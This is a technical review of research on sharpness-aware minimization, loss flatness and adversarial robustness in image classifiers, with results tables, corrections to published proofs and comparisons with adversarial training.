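Adversarial training with an ∞-norm budget ε below η multiplies R₀ by η/(η − ε), because the attack reduces the useful mean of each fragile feature from η to η − ε. Robust accuracy rises with R until R reaches this value. For SAM with a small radius, Zhang and colleagues derive a factor of 1 + ⅔ρ². Setting the two factors equal gives

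2 + 3/ρ² ≈ 2η/ε.

With η = 0.1, adversarial training with an input budget of 0.01 and SAM with a weight radius of about 0.41 each raise R by 11%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM also learns robust features, but less strongly than adversarial training does at the same radius.

The factor for SAM contains an algebraic error. The proof replaces exp(−w₁²/2n) with exp(−w₁²), which greatly exaggerates the effect when there are many fragile features. With the correct term, the factor is

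1 + ρ²/(3n).

With 100 fragile features, matching the same input budget then takes a weight radius of about 5.8 instead of 0.41.

The proof also sets every fragile feature's weight to 1 and perturbs only w₁. Fixing the scale is harmless in ordinary or adversarial training, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no decision. It matters for SAM, because a perturbation of fixed length has less effect on larger weights. If nothing limited the weights' size, they could grow until the perturbation had almost no effect, and R would return to R₀.

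Even without these problems, the model could not explain why SAM keeps its clean accuracy. When the fragile features share one weight, R determines every decision the classifier makes, so if SAM and adversarial training reach the same R, they produce the same classifier with the same clean accuracy. R₀ maximizes clean accuracy, so raising R above R₀ must reduce clean accuracy in the model, but in the experiments SAM usually improved it. SAM normally helps with the gap between training and test data, which the model doesn't include.

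### Results on CIFAR

The main experiments use a PreAct ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs and attacked by AutoAttack with a 2-norm budget of 32/255. The table gives averages over three runs, with ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and by Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
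|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, ∞-norm, 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, 2-norm, 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

On CIFAR-10, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised accuracy on adversarial inputs by 20 points over SGD, a little over a third of the gain from 2-norm adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, SAM gained 14 points and adversarial training gained 46. Obscured gradients probably don't explain SAM's gains, because AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients. SAM also raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 35.2% to 54.9% under StAdv, which distorts an image's geometry instead of changing its pixel values independently.

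Zhang and colleagues open their paper by comparing SAM with Adam on CIFAR-100, where SAM reaches 25.4% robust accuracy and Adam reaches 3.4%. SGD is the fairer baseline, and it reaches 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, replacing Adam with SGD raises robust accuracy by 18 points, almost as much as replacing SGD with SAM. At such small perturbation budgets, robustness evidently depends a good deal on training choices that aren't usually considered defences.

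The size of the gain also depends on the network. In a comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10, SAM added 11.9 points for the PreAct ResNet-18 but 2.4 for a WideResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. The ResNet's figures in that comparison match those for ρ = 0.1, so a larger radius might have increased the gains for the other two. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more varied images, SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%. Adversarial training reached 32.8%, but its clean accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 57.9% for SAM.

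Two of the CIFAR-10 tables give different accuracies under AutoAttack for SAM with ρ = 0.3, 47.8% in one and 57.8% in the other, though both give 95.4% clean accuracy. The lower figure fits better with the results at neighbouring radii, 48.1% at ρ = 0.2 and 51.8% at ρ = 0.4. SAM's best result, 58.4% at ρ = 0.5, comes from the table with the higher figure, so it deserves some caution.

AWP was far more robust than SAM. In the same tests on CIFAR-10, its 2-norm version reached 86.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.7% clean accuracy, both slightly better than adversarial training. SAM with ρ = 0.4 had five points more clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was over 34 points lower. Weight perturbations can help when added to adversarial training, but they are a weak replacement for it on their own.

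### When accuracy comes first

Zhang and colleagues accept that adversarial training gives more robustness than SAM. But they argue that many users cannot accept losing five or ten points of clean accuracy, and that SAM does not reduce clean accuracy. SAM also takes much less computation than adversarial training with ten PGD steps. Someone who already uses SAM for its accuracy gets the extra robustness without any additional computation.

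The comparison is less favourable to SAM when adversarial training also uses a small perturbation budget. The adversarially trained networks in the main table were trained against attacks four or eight times as large as those in the test, which lowered their clean accuracy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), includes milder adversarial training. It uses the same architecture and ten steps of PGD. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results.

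| Training method | Clean | ∞-norm, 1/255 | ∞-norm, 2/255 | 2-norm, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 51.7% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial training, 2-norm, 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 84.5% |
| Adversarial training, ∞-norm, 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% | 86.4% |

Adversarial training with a 2-norm budget of 16/255 has almost the same clean accuracy as SAM and is 20 to 46 points more robust. On this dataset, even a user who puts accuracy first has little reason to choose SAM as a defence.

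On CIFAR-100 there is more of a trade-off. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training at 16/255 reached 74.3% clean accuracy, about two points below SGD and four below SAM with ρ = 0.4. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.9%, more than twice SAM's 25.4%. Training at 16/255 was also slightly more robust at this test budget than training at 128/255, and its clean accuracy was ten points higher. SAM makes sense here only if four points of clean accuracy matter more than 32 points of robust accuracy.

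SAM's compute advantage would probably also disappear at these small perturbation budgets, because FGSM training takes about as much compute as SAM and did not collapse at budgets this small in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments. FGSM training at a small budget is the natural comparison for SAM at equal compute, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues include it.

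SAM's robustness tends to grow with its radius ρ, but a large radius can reduce clean accuracy. *Going Further* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet reached 69.8% clean accuracy with SGD, 70.3% with SAM at its original radius, and 67.9% with SAM at a large radius. The radius that gives the most robustness may therefore reduce accuracy on larger datasets.

### Segmentation, text and corrupted images

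Zhang and colleagues also tested SAM on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. On the VOC2012 dataset, under an ∞-norm attack of 1/255, SAM scored at most 40.4, compared with 37.7 for SGD and 50.2 for adversarial training at the same budget. On clean images, SAM scored 68.6 and the adversarially trained network only 50.8. On the Stanford background dataset, the best SAM run scored 58.7 under attack, close to adversarial training's 59.0, and SAM was about five points better on clean images. The Stanford result is one of the stronger ones for SAM, though the attack on that dataset lowered no network's score by much.

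For text, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Two attacks, PSO and IGA, searched for word-level changes that would reverse the model's answer. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PSO success | IGA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
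| SAM, ρ = 0.05 | 84.6% | 17.1% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial training on PSO examples | 83.8% | 16.9% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial training on IGA examples | 84.0% | 22.1% | 71.7% |

Adversarial training did slightly better than SAM against the attack it had trained on, but SAM helped against both attacks, which is useful when someone does not know which to expect. However, the adversarial training here was weaker than the kind used for images, because it added adversarial examples to the training set instead of solving an inner maximization at each update. Three quarters of the IGA attacks also still succeeded against the model trained with SAM.

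The results on corrupted images are harder to accept. Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images damaged by noise, blur, weather effects and other common corruptions. They report average accuracies of 34.9% for SGD, 32.6% for SAM and 15.7% for ∞-norm adversarial training, and conclude that SAM is far better than adversarial training in realistic conditions. Even by these figures, SAM does slightly worse than SGD, although its adaptive variant reaches 36.7%.

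Other researchers have obtained very different numbers from the same benchmark. Aizawa and Hayashi (2025), in *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*, report 74.1% accuracy for SGD and 75.8% for SAM with a ResNet-18. Yoo and Yoon found that adversarial training with FGSM reduced the average error from 30.5% to 24.1%. The studies used different selections of corruptions, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Zhang and colleagues' test, changes in brightness alone reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 84.5% to 16.1%. A plausible explanation is that Zhang and colleagues made an error in preparing the corrupted images, and their comparison with adversarial training should carry little weight until someone repeats it.

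### Later tests and the usual budgets

*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) repeats part of the experiment, using SAM with ρ = 0.4 as a baseline for a new variant. On CIFAR-10, SAM reached 55.5% accuracy under PGD at an ∞-norm budget of 1/255 and 64.3% at a 2-norm budget of 32/255. Both figures are within a point of Wei and colleagues' results. The comparison includes no network trained with SGD, so it confirms SAM's level of robustness but not its improvement over ordinary training. The paper also notes that the earlier papers never stated their attack's step size, so it used the value from their published code.

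The new variant adjusts ρ during training so that the estimated rise in the loss stays constant, which lengthens the perturbation when the gradient is small. It was 0.8 to 2.4 points more robust than SAM. These tests used only PGD, which probably overestimates robustness here. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SAM with ρ = 0.4 had 58.6% accuracy under 2-norm PGD but 51.8% under AutoAttack at the same budget, while 2-norm adversarial training had 84.8% under both attacks.

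All these image-classification tests use budgets well below the usual 8/255 under the ∞-norm and 128/255 under the 2-norm. Zhang and colleagues use an eighth of the usual ∞-norm budget and a quarter of the usual 2-norm budget. Even at these small budgets, SAM's robustness falls quickly as the budget grows. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, doubling the ∞-norm budget from 1/255 to 2/255 reduced SAM's accuracy from 56.1% to 15.6%, while the accuracy of the network adversarially trained at 16/255 fell only from 82.2% to 61.7%. SAM alone is unlikely to keep much accuracy at 8/255.

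The closest evidence at the usual budgets comes from networks that Yoo and Yoon flattened with data augmentation rather than SAM. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of augmentation, three of which gave flatter networks than ordinary training by all three of their measures. Under PGD with a 2-norm budget of 0.5 (about 128/255), the ordinarily trained network had 22.3% robust accuracy and the three flatter networks had between 23.7% and 34.8%. With an ∞-norm budget of 8/255, the ordinarily trained network had 1.5% and the flatter networks had at most 0.5%.

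The 2-norm improvement may partly reflect higher accuracy in general, since augmentation also raised clean accuracy from about 90% to almost 96%. The 2-norm attack was also weak, because its 20 steps of length 0.0125 could move an image at most 0.25 from the starting point of the search, half the stated budget. The ∞-norm result does not depend on a strong attack, because seven steps of PGD were enough to defeat all of these networks almost completely.

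## Measuring flatness in adversarially trained networks

SAM flattens the clean loss, the loss on unaltered inputs, but this alone gives little protection at the usual attack budgets. Adversarial training instead minimizes the robust loss L_adv(w), the loss on attacked inputs. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) asked whether adversarially trained networks that are more robust lie in flatter regions of the robust loss. They found a strong correlation between robustness and flatness, but much of it seems to reflect how badly each network had overfitted, and later studies found a less consistent relation.

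### Two measures of flatness

Wu and colleagues had judged flatness by eye, from plots of the robust loss along random directions. Such plots can be misleading, because when Stutz and colleagues trained networks with the Adam optimizer or with batches of eight images, the loss curves looked sharper than those of their standard network even though the new networks were more robust.

They therefore defined two numerical measures. Both limit the weight change in each layer l in the same way as AWP, ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖, and both record how much the robust loss on test images rises:

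- the average rise is the mean of L_adv(w + v) − L_adv(w) over random v;
- the worst rise is the maximum of L_adv(w + v) − L_adv(w) over all permitted v.

Stutz and colleagues call these average-case and worst-case flatness, although a larger value means a sharper loss. For the average rise, they draw ten random weight changes with γ = 0.5 and run 20 steps of PGD on the images for each. For the worst rise, they run PGD on the weights and images jointly, taking 20 steps from each of ten starting points.

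The worst rise needs a much smaller γ. In the standard network, random changes of up to half of each layer's norm raised the robust loss by 1.21, while adversarial changes of only 0.3% raised it by 6.48. (The main paper gives the second radius as 0.075%, but its values match those that the *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* lists for 0.3%.)

Like Wu and colleagues' plots, both measures require a new attack for every set of weights, because input changes computed for w can understate the robust loss at w + v. For the earlier loss wδ, with δ between −1 and 1, the worst δ at w = 0.1 is 1, which gives a robust loss of 0.1. If the weight moves to −0.5, keeping the old δ gives a loss of −0.5, an apparent fall of 0.6. A new attack gives δ = −1 and a loss of 0.5, a rise of 0.4.

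If the worst input change is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the same slope at w whether or not the attack is repeated. For small weight changes, reusing old adversarial examples therefore gives the right slope but underestimates the curvature, which is what matters for flatness at a minimum. The same problem affects existing Hessian measures of the robust loss, which generally hold the adversarial examples fixed, as Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025) point out in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*.

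### The scaling check

To test whether their measures depend on the scale of the weights, Stutz and colleagues multiplied all the convolutional weights of one network by ½ or by 2. Batch normalization cancels the change, so the network's predictions and robustness stay practically the same.

| Scale of the weights | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Average rise | Worst rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| × ½ | 7936 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
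| × 1 | 1990 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| × 2 | 505 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

Doubling the weights halves the relative size of any fixed change, and curvature depends on the square of that size, so the eigenvalue falls to about a quarter of its value. The small differences in the other two columns come from random sampling.

The eigenvalue also failed to rank training methods by robustness. It was 5773 for a network trained with Entropy-SGD, an optimizer that seeks wide regions of low loss, although that network was more robust than the standard one. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the eigenvalue's dependence on scale. Another possible reason is that they computed this Hessian from the clean loss, so it describes a different surface than their own measures do.

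### The correlation across training methods

In their main experiment, Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, using seven-step PGD with an ∞-norm budget of 8/255. By default they did not stop early, so that any overfitting would show. They varied the loss function, the data, the optimizer, the activation function and the strength of regularization. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack but robust loss with PGD, because AutoAttack stops as soon as it finds an error and so cannot estimate the highest loss.

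The table gives some of their results as robust accuracy instead of error rates. Label noise means giving some training images random labels, and Mish is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Average rise | Worst rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 56.8% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 46.0% | 52.1% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
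| AWP | 45.7% | 56.9% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 43.8% | 70.0% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 84.2% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 53.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Mish | 40.2% | 94.7% | 1.56 | 3.54 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 92.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Standard adversarial training | 37.2% | 89.3% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all of Stutz and colleagues' models, the Pearson correlation between the robust loss and the average rise was 0.85, so a linear fit accounts for about 72% of the variation. The correlation with the worst rise was 0.54, which accounts for 29%. The relation with the average rise also held for published models from RobustBench, most of which have larger architectures. It was weaker when the team measured flatness on training images, the only images available for predicting performance on new data.

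The worst rise is a noisy measure. Training the standard network a second time changed it from 6.49 to 5.1, which is more than the difference between TRADES and Mish. This noise may partly explain the lower correlation.

The average rise in the clean loss was much less closely related to the robust loss, with a correlation of only 0.27, so these results give little support to using SAM to flatten the clean loss as a defence. As with AWP, every network in the comparison had also trained on adversarial inputs. The 0.85 correlation therefore concerns how well robustness carries over to new images, and doesn't show whether flatness alone could make a network robust.

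### AWP in adversarial directions

The worst rise for AWP was 2.68, less than half that of standard training. AutoAugment and label noise had lower values, 0.69 and 0.93, even though they do not perturb the weights and AWP trains against adversarial weight changes. In plots, the AWP network looked particularly sharp along adversarial directions but was among the flattest along random ones.

The measure is stricter than AWP's training because it takes 20 ascent steps on the weights, with restarts, using test images, whereas AWP takes one step using training images. Networks trained with one-step SAM also look sharper when the search takes more steps. The radius does not explain AWP's result, because Stutz and colleagues trained AWP with γ = 0.01, a larger limit than the measure uses. Whatever the cause, AWP's gain in robustness does not seem to depend on an unusually low worst rise.

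### Sharpening during robust overfitting

In the standard run, the learning rate first fell at epoch 60, which was also the best epoch. Soon afterwards, the robust loss on test images began to climb, eventually to about 4, while the robust loss on training images kept falling. Both the average and the worst rise grew along with the test loss. These measurements quantify what Wu and colleagues had seen in their plots. Training with AWP or with extra unlabelled images avoided both the overfitting and the sharpening.

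Early stopping consistently gave flatter and more robust networks and removed most of the differences between methods. Stutz and colleagues divided the methods into three groups by their final robustness. At the end of training, the best group averaged 45.7% robust accuracy and the worst group 39.0%. With early stopping, those two groups averaged 46.4% and 45.6%, and the middle group was lowest at 44.0%.

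Most of the spread in final robustness therefore arose after the best epoch, and the correlation with flatness may largely reflect the difference between methods that overfit and methods that don't. Entropy-SGD was the flattest method in the table, with the lowest average rise, but with early stopping its robust accuracy was 43.1%, compared with 45.4% for standard training.

### When the loss falls but the errors remain

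Stutz and colleagues correlate flatness with robust loss rather than robust accuracy because the relation between loss and accuracy changes at a robust loss of about 2.3, the loss from assigning equal probability to each of the ten classes. Above 2.3, images that the network gets wrong with high confidence dominate the average loss. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.1% to 10% lowers the loss on an image from 6.9 to 2.3, but the network can still assign another class a higher probability. Below 2.3, further reductions in the average loss usually brought fewer errors.

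Label smoothing roughly halved the average rise, from 1.21 to 0.65, and also reduced the robust loss, but it improved robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. In the extreme case, a network whose weights are all zero gives every class the same probability, so its robust loss is 2.3, well below the overfitted network's 4. Both of its rises are exactly zero because the permitted weight changes shrink to zero, but its accuracy is only 10%.

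Confidence may also inflate the correlation. Suppose a network gets a two-class image wrong by a score difference of 2, and a weight change increases the difference to 3. The loss rises by 0.92, from 2.13 to 3.05. If we double all the scores, no decision changes, but the loss starts at 4.02 and rises by 1.98. The more confident network has a higher and sharper robust loss, even though it makes exactly the same errors. The scaling check does not cover this case because it left the scores practically unchanged.

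### Regularization as a common cause

Stutz and colleagues suggest that strong regularization makes networks robust by leading them to flatter minima. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, in which regularization stops the network from fitting the training images too closely, which produces both flatness and better test robustness. AutoAugment, AWP and Entropy-SGD all left robust accuracy on the training images below 57%, compared with 89.3% for standard training. TRADES fits this explanation less well, because it reached 84.2% on the training images while its average rise was less than half that of the standard network, but it also uses a different loss.

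A much larger study, *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), lets us compare networks that fit the training data about equally well. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings that included the architecture, the training method, AWP and early stopping. They computed Stutz's average rise on the training images and compared it with two outcomes using Kendall's rank correlation, with ten-step PGD as the attack.

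The correlation between sharpness and robust accuracy on test images was −0.42, so the flatter network was more robust in about 71% of pairs, which agrees with the earlier result. But the correlation between sharpness and the gap between training and test robustness was −0.36, so sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps.

The two results are compatible because the study included networks without adversarial training. Such a network has almost no robust accuracy on training or test images, so its gap is small and its test robustness is poor. If its robust loss is also sharp, it pushes both correlations in the directions Kim and colleagues found. When they kept only networks whose loss on adversarial training images was at most 1.5, the correlation with the gap shrank to −0.15.

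That training loss was one of the best predictors of the gap, with a correlation of −0.78. Networks that fitted the adversarial training images more closely tended to have larger gaps. Among networks with similar training loss, the correlation between the average rise and the gap was only −0.12. Flatness therefore added little to the training loss as a predictor, as we would expect if regularization were the common cause. The study doesn't rule out a causal role for flatness, since it also compared existing networks instead of changing flatness alone.

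### Combining curvature with the size of the weights

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, propose a measure that combines curvature with weight norms. It comes from a PAC-Bayes bound that adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the weights W of each layer. If H is the Hessian for that layer, its contribution to the bound is at most

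‖W‖² / (2λσ²) + σ² tr H,

where λ is a constant. More noise makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Choosing the best σ² for each layer leaves √(2/λ) times the sum over layers of

√(‖W‖² tr H),

and this sum is the weight-curvature index. Like the average and worst rise, it does not change when a layer is rescaled.

In adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the index rose and fell roughly with the robust generalization gap. This is weaker evidence than a comparison between methods, because any two quantities that grow after the learning rate drops will appear to move together.

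Xu and Zhang also adjusted the learning rate whenever the index passed a threshold. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.0% at the final epoch, compared with 46.4% for the usual schedule, but the lead at the best epoch was only 0.8 points. Thresholds from 10 to 100 gave similar results, so the exact value of the index may matter less than the change in learning rate.

### A sharper network that is more robust

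Cao and colleagues studied adversarial training spread over many machines, called agents. In centralized training, all the agents update one shared model. In decentralized training, each agent keeps its own copy, trains it on its own part of the data and repeatedly averages its weights with its neighbours' weights. The disagreement between copies helps them leave sharp minima. Cao and colleagues prove that, for large batches and small attack budgets, decentralized training moves away from a minimum faster than centralized training, and so tends to end up in flatter regions.

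Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used a WideResNet and 16 agents. At an ∞-norm budget of 3/255, the decentralized networks were both flatter and more robust than the centralized ones. At 8/255, networks trained with diffusion, one of the two decentralized methods, were noticeably sharper than the centralized networks but still more robust under AutoAttack. When each agent used batches of 128, they had 38.7% accuracy under this attack at the end of training, compared with 35.9% for the centralized networks. The diffusion networks' clean accuracy was also 13 points higher.

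Large batches had left the centralized network poorly trained, with a much higher training error at this budget. It was flat partly because it had not learned enough. Entropy-SGD similarly combined a low average rise with low robust accuracy on the training images. Cao and colleagues judged flatness from plots along random directions, a method Stutz and colleagues had found unreliable, so the size of the difference in sharpness is uncertain. The accuracy figures do not depend on the plots. Like the larger study, they suggest that fitting the training data well matters at least as much as having a flat robust loss.

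## Flat around the data and still not robust

Correlations between trained networks cannot show whether flatness itself limits what an attacker can do. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive a bound in which a flatter loss gives each input a larger neighbourhood where the loss stays low. Their experiments show that this protection is limited, because a network can be flat merely from being confident and is often just as flat around adversarial inputs that it gets wrong. A later critique found an error in the proof.

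### Relative sharpness of the last layer

The last layer of a classifier multiplies a vector of features φ(x), which the earlier layers compute from the input, by a weight matrix W with one row per class. The resulting scores determine the class probabilities p_j. Walter and colleagues define relative sharpness as

κ = ‖W‖² tr H,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to W alone. For cross-entropy on a single input, this has a closed form:

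κ = ‖W‖² · Σ p_j(1 − p_j) · ‖φ(x)‖².

To derive it, let y_j be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to row j of W is (p_j − y_j)φ(x). Differentiating again removes y_j, which is constant, and leaves diagonal entries p_j(1 − p_j)φ_i². Relative sharpness therefore depends on the network's confidence but not on whether its prediction is correct.

Because of the factor ‖W‖², doubling W and halving the features leaves κ unchanged.

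The measure is a simplified upper bound on one that Petzka, Kamp and colleagues developed in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) to explain performance on new data. Across 110 small networks trained on CIFAR-10, their original measure tracked the generalization gap better than four others, including the plain trace of the Hessian and the norm of the weights.

Walter and colleagues focus on the last layer because ReLU layers add no curvature, except at their kinks. If the Hessian with respect to the final scores is zero, the curvature in each earlier layer's weights is also zero. This does not hold for transformers, where attention can add curvature.

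### From an input change to a robust radius

The proof applies the linear-layer argument behind SAM's supposed duality to the last layer, and treats everything before it as a single function:

1. Suppose the earlier layers stretch any input change by at most a factor C, and the features have length at least r. An input change of length ε then moves the features by at most Cε.
2. Write the new features as φ(x) + aQφ(x), where Q is a rotation or reflection and a is at most Cε/r.
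3. Since W(φ + aQφ) = (W + aWQ)φ, changing the input has the same effect on the scores as changing the weights by aWQ.
4. Expand the loss in powers of this weight change.

The expansion limits the rise in the loss to

a‖W‖‖G‖ + ½a²κ + remainder,

where G is the gradient of this example's loss with respect to W. Walter and colleagues assume that the network is at a minimum, drop the gradient term and bound the remainder using the third derivatives of the loss. With N weights in the last layer, the rise is then at most

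(C²/2r²) κε² + (NC⁶/24r³) ε³.

Setting this equal to a tolerated rise τ gives a radius within which the loss should stay low. When the first term dominates, the radius is about (r/C)√(2τ/κ), so cutting κ to a quarter doubles it. (The paper gives a cube root here, because the proof divides by the wrong coefficient when it solves the cubic equation.) As κ approaches zero, the radius stops growing and levels off at

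(r/C²)(24τ/N)^(1/3).

This limit can be very small. The network keeps the correct label while the loss is below ln 2, or 0.69, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and C = 10, the guaranteed radius would be only about 0.0015 even if the last layer were perfectly flat, while the usual 2-norm budget is about 0.5. Walter and colleagues say that they did not intend the bound to be tight, but it does show that flatness in the last layer doesn't account for how strongly the earlier layers amplify an input change.

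### Scaling the last layer

Walter and colleagues tested the theory on four convolutional architectures trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To change the sharpness without retraining, they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They ran a weak PGD attack of 25 steps, each of length 0.001, and measured every scaled network's loss along the attack's path. The total budget of 0.025 is a twentieth of the usual budget, and the original ResNet-18 still classified 90.3% of the attacked images correctly.

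Larger factors gave smaller rises in the loss, as the theory predicts. With a factor of 0.5, the loss on a typical image rose steadily from the first step. With a factor of 50, it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then shot up. The flat stretch was longer for images where the original network had lower relative sharpness, though this relation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

A classifier with one feature and two classes reproduces this pattern. If the feature is 1 and the class weights are 1 and −1, the correct class scores 2 higher than the other. An attack that halves the feature doesn't change the predicted label, but one that changes the feature to −1 does.

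| | Original weights | Weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 2 | 10 |
| Probability of the correct class | 88.1% | 99.995% |
| Relative sharpness | 0.42 | 0.0045 |
| Rise in loss when the feature is halved | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| Rise in loss when the feature is reversed | 2 | 10 |

Scaling the weights by 5 multiplies ‖W‖² by 25 but divides p(1 − p) by about 2,313, so relative sharpness falls by a factor of about 92.5. The predicted label for every input stays the same, so every perturbation of an input that flipped its label before still does.

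The example also explains the sudden rise. As the scale grows, the loss approaches zero everywhere on the correct side of the decision boundary and becomes very steep on the other side. The flat stretch can therefore extend only as far as the boundary, which scaling does not move.

A larger scale does not always lower relative sharpness either. In this example, halving the weights also reduces it, from 0.42 to 0.20. Relative sharpness is highest at a score gap of about 2.4, where the growth in ‖W‖² offsets the fall in p(1 − p). Walter and colleagues describe a pattern in which larger weights give a flatter network. That pattern holds for examples that the network already classifies with a wider gap than this.

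### Confidence that looks like robustness

Walter and colleagues also attacked scaled ResNet-18 networks with ten steps of PGD at the usual ∞-norm budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0% for the original network and 93% when they multiplied the last layer by 100. But the scaled networks misclassified every adversarial image made for the original network.

They conclude that the flat loss stops gradient attacks from finding adversarial inputs that are still there. The rounding failure that Croce and Hein found in PGD is a more specific explanation. With two classes, scaling the scores changes the size of the input gradient but not the sign of any of its entries, and PGD under the ∞-norm uses only the signs. In exact arithmetic, the attack would therefore follow the same path however flat the loss was. In 32-bit arithmetic, a score gap above about 104 makes the wrong class's probability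 round to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. Multiplying the scores by 100 therefore removes the gradient for any image with an original gap above about 1.

Other measures besides relative sharpness have the same problem. As the scale grows, the Hessian at a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially, while the weights grow only linearly. The argument therefore applies to any measure bounded by a power of the weight norm times a positive power of the Hessian's size.

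Flatness has the same weakness as a guide to performance on new data. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that some networks fit all the training data and are arbitrarily flat, so flatness guarantees generalization only when combined with a further condition, such as low confidence. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) also notes that relative flatness changes with confidence. In its experiments on modular arithmetic, SAM without weight decay produced much flatter transformers that still only memorized their training examples. Transformers trained with weight decay did generalize, and adding SAM reduced the number of epochs this took by up to a factor of four.

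### Flat regions on the wrong side of the boundary

Walter and colleagues also measured relative sharpness at each step of an ordinary PGD attack at 8/255, without scaling the network. Sharpness rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that the peak comes around the third step on CIFAR-10. Its title refers to the flat region after the peak.

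The closed form explains the peak, since p(1 − p) is large near the decision boundary, where the network's prediction is uncertain. Farther past the boundary, the network is confident in the wrong class, and p(1 − p) is as small as for a confident correct answer. In the two-class example, score gaps of 10 and −10 give the same relative sharpness, so one cannot tell from the curvature around a single prediction whether it is right.

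The same pattern appeared in four earlier layers of a WideResNet, but it was weaker in language models. Walter and colleagues attacked Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco by searching for adversarial prompts, and the prompts rarely reached a truly flat region. The researchers suggest that attacks on text are weaker because text changes only in discrete steps.

Adversarial training moved the flat region further from the original image. In the 2024 experiments, Walter and colleagues trained WideResNets at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them at 12/255. Attacks on networks trained at budgets below 4/255 reached peak sharpness later than attacks on an ordinary network, then entered a flat region. Attacks on networks trained at budgets above 5/255 stayed in sharp regions. A longer attack at 24/255 reached flat regions in more of the networks.

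Walter and colleagues repeated the scaling test on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This more robust network had flat stretches roughly 20 times as long as the ordinary network's, but its last layer was slightly sharper, with a trace of H of 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. They attributed the greater sharpness to the robust network's lower confidence.

Relative sharpness may still help detect attacks. A simple threshold on it separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images with 92% accuracy on a WideResNet. This test was preliminary and did not include an attacker who knew about the threshold and tried to evade it.

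### A minimum of the average loss

*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) objects to the step that removes the gradient term. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of individual examples can be nonzero and cancel out. An attacker who changes one input can exploit that example's gradient.

Opazo's counterexample has one feature and three training examples, all with feature value 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. With class weights of 0 and ln 2, the network gives class 1 a probability of two thirds, which minimizes the average loss. Changing the feature from 1 to 0.99 for a class 1 example raises its loss by 0.00232, over 210 times the 0.000011 that the published bound allows. The missing gradient term accounts for almost all of the difference. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the bound gives a safe radius of 0.030, but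 a change of only 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerated amount.

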